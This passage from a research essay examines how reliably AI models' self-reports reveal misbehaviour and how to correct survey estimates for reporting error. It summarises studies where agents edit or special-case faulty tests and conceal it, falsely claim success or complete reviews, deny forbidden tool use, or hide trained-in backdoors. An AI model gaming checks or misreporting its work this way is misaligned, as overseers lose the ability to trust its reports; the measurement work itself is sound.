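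This pattern is common in medicine. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, analysed 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses. Within a meta-analysis, the odds of detecting a true case were 47% higher in the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence than in the quarter with the lowest, and the odds of correctly clearing a healthy person were 53% lower. A test with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity in the lowest-prevalence quarter would have about 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the highest.

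When sensitivity and specificity differ between groups, the correction can produce an impossible estimate. Suppose a team measures a test's sensitivity as 85% and its specificity as 90% in a group where a condition is common, then applies those figures to a group where the true prevalence is 5%. If the test's sensitivity is actually 80% and its specificity 95% in the second group, it flags 8.75% of people, and the formula gives a prevalence of −1.7%.

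Murad and colleagues mention that, besides severity, imperfect reference standards may also contribute, because they may distort the measured accuracy less where prevalence is higher. Of the 92 systematic reviews in the analysis, only 14 discussed the problem and only 7 analysed their data by prevalence.

Rule-breaking comes in degrees too, from stretching a vague instruction to deleting the tests. If a team validates its question on tasks designed to provoke blatant cheating, the sensitivity it measures may be higher or lower than the sensitivity for the borderline cases that make up an ordinary survey.

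Error rates can also change over time, which matters when tracking a trend. *Temporal trends in misclassification patterns* compares measured and self-reported obesity in three successive health surveys in Ireland. The measured rate was higher than the self-reported rate by 4.4 percentage points in the first survey, 7.9 in the second and 10.0 in the third. Correcting the later two surveys with error rates from the first would have underestimated obesity.

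### One judge, two models

AI judges show the same instability, even though a judge's verdicts, unlike self-reports, all come from one fixed model. In the case study in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, two judges read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions and decided whether it led to the right answer. The judges did not see the final answers. The questions have known answers, so the true accuracy of both models was available for comparison. One third of the questions served as validation data.

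On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.382 for Qwen and 0.094 for Gemma, and the interval for Gemma included zero. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Gemma was in fact the more accurate model, by 4.8 points:

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | +4.8 | |
| Raw judgments | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Both corrected with Qwen's error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
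| Each corrected with its own | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The raw judgments gave a difference between the models with the wrong sign. Correcting both models with Qwen's error rates more than doubled the error in that difference, and the resulting interval excluded the true value by a wide margin. Correcting each model with its own error rates removed this false precision, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

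The study recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two, with intervals. This gives a clear warning for biology but not for mathematics, where the interval for the difference in J included zero. The two models were practically tied in mathematics, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0. Failing to find a difference in error rates is weak evidence that there is none, particularly when the true gap between the models is small.

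These results limit the claim by Lee and colleagues that the same correction is robust to "distribution shift" between validation and test data. The claim is mathematically correct, but it covers only the easier kind of shift, in which the share of correct answers changes while Pr(report | truth), and therefore Se and Sp, stays fixed. They justify this assumption by noting that evaluators commonly use the same judge and prompt for both datasets. However, Mistral Large had the same prompt for Gemma and Qwen, and its error rates still differed. The medical studies also suggest that Se and Sp often change when prevalence does.

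### What the remedies need

The most direct remedy is to calibrate each model separately. Edwards and colleagues apply the Rogan–Gladen formula within each group, using that group's error rates. Doing the same here recovers the true rates of 10% for model A and 20% for model B. This requires a validation set for every model, with enough cheating and enough honest episodes in each. If the team surveys 1,000 episodes per model and validates on 100 cheating and 100 honest episodes per model, the variance formula given earlier yields a 95% interval of −2 to 22 points for the true 10-point difference. With 200 of each kind, the interval only just excludes zero, and with 400 it runs from 2 to 18 points.

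Finding these episodes may be the hard part. Model A cheats in one episode in ten, so the team would have to check about 2,000 at random to find 200 with cheating. That is twice the size of the survey, and the team could estimate A's cheating rate from the checked episodes without any self-reports.

The judge study also tests PPI++, which starts from the average of the human-labelled answers and uses the judge only to refine it. When J is close to zero, PPI++ gives the judge almost no weight, so its error doesn't grow sharply as the Rogan–Gladen estimate's does. In biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead, estimating it at about 14 points. PPI++ too needs labels for each model.

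Stratification helps when a known feature of the episodes explains why error rates differ. Edwards and colleagues set out three steps: estimate sensitivity and specificity within each stratum, correct the prevalence within each stratum, and average the results, weighting each stratum by its share of the survey. For example, suppose agents cheat in 20% of both short and long tasks, and admit it 80% of the time after short tasks but 30% after long ones, with a specificity of 98% for both. If 80% of the cheating episodes in the validation data come from short tasks, those data give an overall sensitivity of 70%. But if 80% of the survey's tasks are long, sensitivity in the survey is 40%, and the unstratified correction gives a prevalence of 11%. Correcting short and long tasks separately gives 20% for each.

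To correct within strata, the team must record the relevant feature for every episode in the survey and have both cheating and honest validation episodes in every stratum. Lee and colleagues suggest the same approach for judges whose accuracy varies with answer length. Stratifying can't correct for a feature nobody recorded, and it won't remove a difference in candour between two models on identical tasks.

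Hierarchical models are meant for surveys with too many groups to collect a full validation set for each. They assume that every AI model has its own sensitivity and specificity, drawn from a common distribution, and estimate the average and spread of that distribution together with the individual rates. The estimates for an AI model with many validation episodes stay close to its own measured rates, while those for one with few are closer to the average. Some versions also include prevalence, to estimate whether accuracy rises or falls with it. Murad and colleagues note that these versions need more than ten studies to produce stable estimates. In a survey of AI systems, each AI model takes the place of a study, so the team would need validation data from more than ten AI models.

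If a model has no validation data, its correction has to use the full distribution of error rates from other models. Suppose sensitivity in those models ranges from 30% to 80%, and model B admits cheating in 7.6% of episodes. B's true rate could then be anywhere from 7% to 20%. Model A's 10% lies inside that range, so we can't tell from the survey which model cheats more until somebody checks some of B's episodes.

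## How accurately AI agents report what they have just done

Agents usually finish a task by writing a short report for the user. Researchers can compare that report with the log or test results and count how often agents disclose what went wrong. But an agent can leave out of its report a problem it would disclose if asked directly, so the sensitivities below depend on whether an omission is counted as a denial. As Ghosh's results for Claude models showed, these sensitivities may also be poor predictors of how agents would answer a direct question.

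### What cheating agents disclose

Ozer and Nti ran seven models on the coding tasks in which one test contradicts the specification, with 120 episodes per model. Software classified an agent as cheating if it had edited the test file or if its code passed the faulty test once the original file was restored. The labels in the table come from the two AI judges that read all 467 cheating episodes, and a label counted only if both chose it.

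| Model | Cheating episodes | Recognised the conflict in its reasoning | Called its approach a hack or cheating | Considered being caught | Explained the conflict clearly in its report | Disclosed it at least partly | Misrepresented the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 88% | 31% | 26% | 18% | 61% | 15% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 99% | 35% | 39% | 36% | 60% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 100% | 42% | 26% | 29% | 59% | 13% |
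| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 100% | 17% | 20% | 0% | 14% | 53% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 100% | 57% | 72% | 84% | 100% | 0% |

Overall sensitivity is 30% (142 of 467) if only a clear explanation counts as an admission, and 55% (259 of 467) if partial disclosures count too. Silence counts as denial in both figures.

A partial disclosure mentions the special behaviour without saying that it breaks the specification. One task was to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the faulty test required 100°C to give 210°F instead of 212°F. GPT-5.6 Sol made its code return 210 and reported that the code preserved the test suite's "explicit 100°C calibration expectation". A careful reader could work out what had happened, but most would probably take the phrase for a harmless technical detail.

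Almost every agent recognised the conflict, but the share that explained it clearly ranged from 0% to 84% across models, so failing to notice it can't account for the difference. Thinking about being caught doesn't account for it either. Kimi K3 considered this possibility more often than any other model and disclosed every violation at least partly, while Gemini 3.6 Flash seldom raised it and disclosed the least. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini return only summaries of their reasoning, so their figures for recognising the conflict and considering detection are lower bounds. Gemini typically added a line that returned the expected answer for the exact input in the faulty test, then reported truthfully that all tests passed, without disclosing how it had made that test pass.

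The disclosure figures depend on the two judges, one of which, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the models being judged. It didn't see which model had written each report, and it agreed with the other judge on disclosure in 94% of its own episodes, but no human checked the judges' coding.

The experiment provides no estimate of specificity, because the judges read only the reports of agents that had cheated. Two Claude models never cheated, and they told the user about the faulty test in 238 of 240 episodes. These reports can't count as false admissions, since the agents were describing a real fault in the task.

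### Correcting the count of disclosures

Ozer and colleagues also recorded disclosure in their study of 44 model versions by searching reports for words such as "contradict", "conflict" and "impossible". The search flagged 18.5% of reports from cheating episodes and 72.8% of reports from honest ones.

To check the search, one of the researchers read 120 reports without knowing which model had written them or how the search had classified them. Half came from cheating episodes, and in each half the search had flagged 30 reports and not the other 30. All 60 flagged reports did mention the conflict, but so did 23 of the 60 unflagged ones, often by describing what the test expected without calling it wrong. The published results imply that 12 of these 23 came from cheating episodes and 11 from honest ones. Scaling up gives

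cheating episodes: 0.185 + 0.815 × 12/30 = 51%

honest episodes: 0.728 + 0.272 × 11/30 = 83%

The 95% intervals are 38% to 65% and 78% to 87%. The keyword search missed most of the disclosures by cheating agents, and the gap between the two groups shrinks from 54 to 32 percentage points.

Like the correction for verification bias described earlier, this one uses predictive values within each group rather than the Rogan–Gladen formula. In the validation sample, the search had a sensitivity of 72% (60 of 83) and a specificity of 100%. With those rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula would give a disclosure rate of 26% in cheating episodes and an impossible 101% in honest ones. The 72% comes from a sample with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged reports, and it averages over two very different groups. The corrected figures imply that the search caught about 88% of disclosures in honest episodes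 but only 36% in cheating ones, which is differential error. Cheating agents tended to describe the faulty test in more neutral terms, which a keyword search is bound to miss.

The corrected 51% is best read as an upper limit on the share of cheating agents that confessed. An agent can hardly admit to this kind of cheating without mentioning the faulty test, but it can mention that the test contradicts the specification without saying that it rewrote its code to satisfy that test. Honest agents mention the faulty test more often than cheating ones, because the fault is their reason for leaving the test failing. If a survey team counted every mention as an admission, sensitivity would be 51%, specificity would be 17% and J would be −0.32. Agents had cheated in about 53% of the episodes whose reports mentioned the faulty test, compared with 64% of all episodes.

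Disclosure also varied sharply between versions. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 cheated in all 60 of their episodes, and the search flagged none of their reports. It flagged between 65% and 70% of Kimi K3's reports from cheating episodes, but only between 7% and 19% for the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cheated about as often. These are ranges because the published table doesn't separate each version's cheating episodes from its honest ones. Some of the drop may be due to a change in wording, since the search missed more disclosures by recent versions. Still, a team that had validated its survey on Kimi K3 in July 2026 would have had a badly outdated sensitivity estimate by October.

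### Whether agents admit failure

Agents also report whether they succeeded. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, studied two agents that operate a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard. Both attempted the same 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark that automatically checks whether each task was completed. The stronger agent, built on Qwen3.7-Plus, fully solved 290 tasks and failed 71. It claimed success on 64 of the failed tasks. It ran out of steps on six others, and a content filter stopped it on the remaining one.

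The stronger agent never declared failure, so its sensitivity is 0 out of 71 (95% upper limit about 4%), its specificity is 100% and its J is zero. Sensitivity would rise only to 4% if the three false success claims that acknowledged an obstacle counted as declarations of failure.

The agent's instructions may be partly responsible. They told it to use the command for declaring failure only after unrecoverable errors, and not to second-guess an earlier step that had checked whether the task was possible. That step wrongly approved seven impossible tasks. In four of them, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the task was infeasible but deferred to the check. A different prompt might have produced several admissions from the same model.

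The weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, failed 248 tasks. Kumar and colleagues count 142 self-declared failures but don't report how many of them followed real failures. The other totals limit the possibilities:

| | Failed | Succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed success | 118 | 96 | 214 |
| Did not claim success | 130 | 17 | 147 |
| Total | 248 | 113 | 361 |

Assuming that no run both claimed success and declared failure, all 142 declarations of failure came from the 147 runs in the second row. At most 130 of them can be true and at most 17 can be false, so 125 to 130 are true and 12 to 17 are false. Sensitivity is therefore between 125/248 and 130/248, or 50% to 52%. With 12 to 17 false declarations among the 113 successes, specificity is between 85% and 89%.

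However, exactly 147 of the weaker agent's runs also reached the limit of 100 steps. If these are the same 147 runs, nearly all the "declarations" came from runs that hit the limit, and the software may have recorded a failure that the agent never stated. Sensitivity could then be as low as zero if only failures the agent volunteered are counted. Kumar and colleagues conclude that greater capability removed the willingness to report trouble, but the evidence is thin because it comes from two agents with different software and instructions, and the count for one of them is uncertain.

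They also stress that the stronger agent's success claims were much more reliable, with 81% correct compared with 45% for the weaker agent. These percentages are predictive values, and they differ mainly because the weaker agent failed far more often. The weaker agent's claims were more informative, since it claimed success after 85% of its successes and 48% of its failures, while the stronger agent did so after 92% and 90%. If the weaker agent had claimed success at the same rates as the stronger one after successes and failures, only 32% of its claims would have been correct.

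Some false success claims are probably honest mistakes. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured what agents' own checks could have revealed. Ten models each attempted 89 command-line tasks three times. AI judges marked the point at which an agent first had a complete solution. The researchers recreated that state, ran the official grader on it, and compared the grade with the results of the agent's own tests and inspections.

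Agents checked their work in over 99% of cases. On average, these checks exposed a problem in 61% of wrong solutions and found none in 90% of correct ones. An agent that reported whatever its checks showed would therefore report errors in its first solution with a sensitivity of about 61% and a specificity of about 90%. The figures for final work could differ, because agents repaired about half of the errors they detected.

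More capable models didn't catch a larger share of their errors. GPT-5.5 detected 50%, while the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B detected 70%. But GPT-5.5 got 49% of its first solutions right, compared with 12% for Qwen3.5-9B, so GPT-5.5's errors were probably harder to spot. This is the spectrum effect again, and it could lower the sensitivity of a capable agent's reports even if the agent is no less honest.

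### Unread files and unsupported claims

An agent asked to review 240 files can check its log to see which ones it has opened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* tests whether agents report this correctly. Twelve models performed five review tasks, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs, and were told to report how they had scoped the review. All the files fit within each proprietary model's context window. A file counted as opened if the agent had received at least one line unique to that file.

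Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one required file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In their reports on those runs, they disclosed the gap 152 times, falsely claimed a complete review 409 times, and did neither 213 times. The last two groups count as misleading in the study. Misleading reports followed 59% of incomplete runs for Claude Opus 5 and 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, with the other ten models in between.

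Sensitivity is 20% if silence counts as denial and 27% if silent reports are left out. The choice matters much more for some models. Grok-4.6 disclosed the gap in 20 of 82 incomplete runs but said nothing about it in 54, so its sensitivity is 24% by the first method and 71% by the second. Claude Opus 5 was never silent and scores 41% either way. Whether Grok-4.6 or Claude Opus 5 is more candid depends on how Grok-4.6 would have answered a direct question in those 54 runs.

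Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. When agents falsely claimed a complete review, they missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% when they had opened every file.

In a second experiment, six of the models were instructed either to hand parts of the work to subagents, which are AI agents working under the first, or to do everything themselves. Fewer reviews were incomplete with subagents (195 instead of 342), but the models disclosed the gap in only 6% of the incomplete ones, compared with 19% when working alone. Claude Fable 5 disclosed it in 35% of incomplete reviews when working alone and in none of 22 when it used subagents. The two sets of incomplete reviews may not be comparable, because subagents presumably eliminated the easier gaps. Even so, changing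 one sentence in the prompt greatly changed the same model's sensitivity on the same tasks.

The AI judge that classified these reports gave the same verdict all eight times in 91% of cases, which shows consistency but not accuracy. The study also provides no estimate of specificity, because software labelled the 366 complete runs without checking for false admissions. An agent could in principle make a false admission, for example if it loses track of what its subagents have read.

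In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used real conversations between software developers and their agents rather than test tasks. They compared 435 sampled work reports with the conversation and tool records that preceded them. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported.

This does not imply a sensitivity of 63%, because the 435 reports include many from agents that had nothing to admit, and the false claims include plain errors, such as an agent reporting that a list had infinite scrolling when users had to press a "Load more" button. The figure also depends on whether reports or individual claims are counted. A later part of the study tests an automatic detector on 2,356 claims from these reports, and its results imply that roughly 480 of the claims, or one in five, were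 unfaithful.

Yang and colleagues classified 339 unfaithful claims from other conversations. In 69% of them, the agent overstated what its work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the changes to the wrong repository. Only 4% of the claims misstated which actions the agent had taken. This suggests that a question about a specific act ("Did you edit the test file?") might get more accurate answers than one about success. The evidence is indirect, though, because users are more likely to notice work that fails than a misdescribed step.

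Yang and colleagues selected only cases in which the agent admitted the problem once the user challenged it. These 339 cases therefore can't show how often a challenge leads to an admission.

### From measured rates to a prior

The next table lists sensitivity by model and task. The stricter figure counts vague or silent reports as denials. The more lenient figure counts partial disclosures of cheating as admissions, along with success claims that acknowledge an obstacle. For unread files, the lenient figure excludes silent reports. A dash means nobody measured the rate.

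| Act to admit | Model | Cases | Sensitivity, strict | Sensitivity, lenient | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on a test | GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 18% | 61% | – |
| | Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 36% | 60% | – |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 29% | 59% | – |
| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0% | 14% | – |
| | Kimi K3 | 83 | 84% | 100% | – |
| Leaving files unread | Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 17% | 21% | – |
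| | Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 41% | 41% | – |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 25% | 25% | – |
| | Grok-4.6 | 82 | 24% | 71% | – |
| | GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 4% | 6% | – |
| | GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 10% | 22% | – |
| | GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 5% | 8% | – |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 15% | 21% | – |
| | GLM-5.3 | 60 | 35% | 40% | – |
| | GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 33% | 36% | – |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 15% | 19% | – |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 18% | 19% | – |
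| Failing a desktop task | Qwen3.7-Plus agent | 71 | 0% | 4% | 100% |
| | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 248 | 0–52% | 50–52% | 85–100% |

Without UI-TARS, the strict sensitivities have a median of 18%. Half of them lie between about 10% and 33%, but they range from 0% to 84%. A beta distribution with the same mean and spread is roughly Beta(0.8, 2.7), which puts 95% of its weight between 0.3% and 71%. This is a reasonable starting point for a model nobody has validated, but it is so wide that it adds little information.

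Under such a prior, the corrected estimate varies widely. If the earlier survey, with 60 admissions in 1,000 episodes, had a specificity of 98%, the corrected prevalence would be 5% at Kimi K3's sensitivity of 84%, 13% at a sensitivity of 33%, and 50% at a sensitivity of 10%. The survey result rules out sensitivities below 6%, which eliminates four of the eighteen values, but any higher sensitivity remains possible.

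Disclosure rates can vary between tasks even for the same model. Qwen3.7-Plus clearly disclosed 36% of its cheating on coding tests but none of its failures on desktop tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol clearly disclosed 18% of its cheating but only 5% of its incomplete reviews. The prior therefore has to allow for variation between tasks as well as between models. The table gives little indication of how much rates vary between tasks, because twelve of its nineteen rows come from a single benchmark. For a survey that asks directly, the prior should probably also extend above these figures, because they come from reports in which agents could choose what to mention.

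The bigger gap is in the data on specificity, because the corrected figure depends so heavily on it. Only one agent in the table has a firm specificity figure, and it reached 100% by never admitting anything. Its sensitivity and specificity therefore belong together, since combining its specificity with Kimi K3's sensitivity would simulate an agent that nobody has observed.

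## What a model says it would do

A yes-or-no question about a tendency, such as "Would you cheat on a coding test?", needs a threshold for how often a model must cheat before "yes" is the correct answer. Without one, the question's sensitivity and specificity are undefined.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose a team puts this question to 100 models and also measures how often each of them cheats (the numbers are invented):

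| True cheating rate | Models | Models that answer yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 2 |
| 5% | 30 | 6 |
| 30% | 20 | 8 |
| 80% | 10 | 7 |

The apparent prevalence is 23%. The error rates depend on which models the team counts as cheaters:

| A model counts as a cheater if it cheats in | True prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any episodes at all | 60% | 21/60 = 35% | 38/40 = 95% | 0.30 |
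| at least 10% of episodes | 30% | 15/30 = 50% | 62/70 = 89% | 0.39 |
| at least 50% of episodes | 10% | 7/10 = 70% | 74/90 = 82% | 0.52 |

Raising the threshold for counting a model as a cheater changes sensitivity and specificity even when every model's behaviour and answers stay the same. Sensitivity rises because the models that still count as cheaters are the ones that answer yes most often. Specificity falls because, if a model cheats in 30% of episodes and answers yes, its answer counts as a false admission once the threshold is 50%.

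The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct prevalence at each threshold when used with the error rates from the matching row. But a team that used error rates from a study with a 50% threshold to estimate how many models ever cheat would get 10% instead of 60%.

Even with a fixed threshold, sensitivity depends on the mix of models, which is another example of the spectrum effect. If all the cheaters in another group cheated in 5% of episodes, sensitivity at the lowest threshold would be 20% instead of 35%. The true rates are also hard to measure, because a model that cheats in 5% of episodes has a 36% chance of not cheating in any of 20 episodes. The team needs 59 episodes to bring that chance below 5%.

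The team can avoid the threshold by asking for a number: "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you cheat?" Sensitivity and specificity don't apply to such answers, so the team can instead check whether higher predictions go with higher measured rates, and whether the predictions are too high or too low on average.

### Predicted rates and measured rates

Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict their own rates in nine evaluations. Three use exam questions and measure how often a model answers correctly, abandons a correct answer when the user objects, or picks an answer it believes is wrong because that answer earns more points. The other six measure demographic bias, lying under pressure, using forbidden tools under pressure, breaking an airline's policies, handing airline customers over to a human, and extreme misconduct such as blackmail. They tested six small or mid-size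 models, and tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without reasoning, for twelve entries in total.

Each evaluation has several conditions, such as different exam subjects. Blandfort and Pawar calculated the correlation between each entry's predictions and its measured rates across these conditions. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together exactly, and a correlation near 0 means the predictions don't indicate where the behaviour is more common. An entry that predicted the same rate for every condition scored 0. Blandfort and Pawar left out cases where the measured rates were too noisy or too constant to predict, and they settled on their main claims before scoring the final set of conditions.

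To test whether a correct prediction reflected self-knowledge, they also asked each model about "capable AI agents in general". As a further control, they checked how well the other models' predictions about themselves fitted the model in question:

| What the models saw | Model's prediction about itself | Its prediction about AI agents in general | Other models' predictions about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
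| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

Models' predictions about themselves were almost worthless when they were given only a description. Seeing the exact items helped, but a model's answers about AI agents in general predicted its behaviour as well as its answers about itself did, and other models' answers about themselves predicted it better. Predictions based on the items correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that made them and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. The first figure should be clearly higher if models have private knowledge of their own tendencies.

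Giving models records of their own measured rates in other conditions raised the correlation to 0.19. But Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, reached 0.28 with the same records, so the useful information was in the records.

Only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in exam accuracy was specific to the model, so there was little about each model for its self-report to predict. For breaking airline policies the share was about 97%, yet predictions reached a correlation of only 0.01 when models were given a description and 0.11 when they were shown the items. The items show only the start of a long conversation, which may partly explain the weak correlations. Frontier models' self-reports were no better than those of smaller models, although the interval for the difference, −0.12 to +0.17, is compatible with some improvement.

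### A flattering bias of no fixed size

In the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models put their own rate 15 points lower on average than the rate for AI agents in general. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they put their own rate 7 points higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results, but models put their own rate lower in all six evaluations of harmful behaviour.

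Adding 15 points to every self-report would not correct for this, because the 15 points are the average gap between self-reports and answers about AI agents in general, not between self-reports and measured behaviour. Compared with measured behaviour, self-reports were 2 points too low for picking wrong answers to earn points, 34 points too low for lying under pressure and 42 points too low for using forbidden tools. Adding 15 points would make the first estimate worse and leave the other two far too low. Asking about AI agents in general isn't reliable either, since those answers were 31 points too high for the exam shortcut and 35 points too low for forbidden tools.

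Part of the bias may come from how models interpret the question. They tend to answer "Would you?" with a policy ("I would not"), which counts as a prediction of exactly zero, but they tend to answer the same question about a typical AI assistant by estimating a frequency. In one comparison, 72% of models' answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% of their answers about AI agents in general. A more explicit question can make this worse. When Blandfort and Pawar spelled out that the exam behaviour meant picking a wrong answer for points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction for itself fell from 75% to 0%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 44% to 8%.

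### When every answer is no

All twelve entries predicted that they would use forbidden tools 0% of the time. In the final test, three of them never used the tools, and the other nine used them in about 42% of cases on average.

If these answers are treated as a yes-or-no survey of whether an entry ever uses forbidden tools, their sensitivity is 0/9, their specificity is 3/3 and J is zero. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives 0/0, so no correction is possible. Changing the threshold would change which denials are false, but it would not help because every answer would still be a denial. More validation data would only confirm that J is zero.

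Rewording the question rarely helped. A version in slang, which added that models do this all the time, produced informative answers from Llama 4 Maverick but not from the other models Blandfort and Pawar tried. A list experiment, in which a model reports only how many behaviours on a list apply to it, did not produce informative answers either.

### Comparing models with each other

The correlations so far have been across conditions faced by a single model. To compare models, a survey instead needs the models that describe themselves as more cautious to actually be more cautious. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, using 300 questionnaire items about typical language-model behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Earlier studies had mostly used human personality tests, so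 their poor results might have meant only that human traits don't suit language models.

Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the answers grouped into five traits. Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to everyday prompts. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of them for the same traits, and three AI judges rated the full set, though none rated models from its own developer. The table gives the correlations across models:

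| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | +0.18 | +0.53 | +0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.63 |
| Boldness | +0.10 | −0.11 | +0.55 |
| Verbosity | +0.40 | +0.20 | +0.53 |

The average correlation between self-reports and people's ratings was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Because the ratings were noisy, even a perfect questionnaire could have reached a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait, but that is still far above 0.09. The result for guardedness (how cautious a model is) is especially informative because people and AI judges agreed most about this trait. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded.

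Verbosity is the exception, though with only 25 models its interval is wide, from −0.18 to 0.70. Verbosity here means adding unrequested extras, such as disclaimers and offers of further help. Self-reported verbosity was barely related to how many words a model wrote.

On responsiveness, meaning how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, self-reports agreed much better with AI judges than with people, and differences in length and formatting did not explain this. The evidence is modest (p = 0.04 in a single test), but if it holds up, self-reports and judges share something that people's ratings lack, which is a concern for teams that validate a survey with an AI judge. In the method that pairs a self-report with a judge instead of using a reference standard, a shared error of this kind would make both look more accurate than they are.

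Contreras's prompts were ordinary requests, so the study is stronger evidence about style than about misconduct. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied advice, which is a little closer to consequential behaviour. They asked 25 models how far they agreed with general statements about the advice they give, such as that people should think before acting. They then presented dilemmas based on these statements and told the models to recommend one of two actions. The comparison used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, to exclude those with an obviously correct answer.

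All 25 models placed themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the dilemmas. The midpoint of a seven-point scale needn't correspond to half of the dilemmas, though, and the same models would have given less impulsive advice if the options had been less tempting. Comparing rankings avoids this problem, but the rankings often didn't match. Models that described themselves as more impulsive than others did not reliably give more impulsive advice, and within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement did not consistently go with more advice that fit it.

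### Evidence for self-knowledge

Some of the best evidence that models can predict their own behavior comes from models with extra training. Binder and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, trained models on their own responses. Each model then predicted its own responses better than a different model trained on the same responses did. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, note that the tasks were simple, such as predicting the second character of a response, and that the advantage did not extend to longer outputs.

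Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training on four models. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting its response to a single prompt rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its self-reported and measured rates of behaviour barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. Training models on their own rates improved some predictions of those rates, but it also changed the behaviour they were learning to predict. Predicting a single response therefore seems to be a different skill from estimating how often a behaviour occurs, which is the skill a survey of tendencies relies on.

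Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, come closer to what such a survey needs. They trained models to have a particular tendency, such as writing insecure code, and the models could then describe it without any training in self-description. Some models could also identify, to some extent, whether they had a backdoor, which is unexpected behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Blandfort and Pawar's results don't contradict this, because they tested tendencies that arose in ordinary training, which may be weaker and less uniform than deliberately trained ones. But models with a trained-in tendency won't necessarily report it. In Prasanna and colleagues' study, models that had also learned to hide their trait reported it on average in only 4% to 22% of answers, depending on the instructions.

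Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that models' ability to report on their own internal states grows with their general capability. Experiments like this can measure error rates cleanly. If researchers plant a state inside the model in some trials and not in others, the share of planted states it reports (the hit rate) is the sensitivity, and the share of other trials in which it wrongly reports one is the false-alarm rate, or 1 − Sp. However, those rates apply to questions about the model's current internal state. For questions about tendencies, Blandfort and Pawar found no clear improvement with capability.

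Some evidence also links models' stated preferences to their behavior. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether models' preferences predict what they do, a link they treat as a precondition for misalignment. Blandfort and Pawar count this study among those that found such a link in particular settings. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models' persistence in an agentic task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money.

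A model's stated preferences can fail to predict its behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The rankings correctly predicted 94% of further choices, so the preferences were consistent, but the paper reports a gap between those preferences and the models' behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences from a questionnaire to predict models' choices in the final round of games, when they no longer had to plan ahead. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own monetary payoff, while their accuracy for the partner's payoff and the environment varied with the game and the model.

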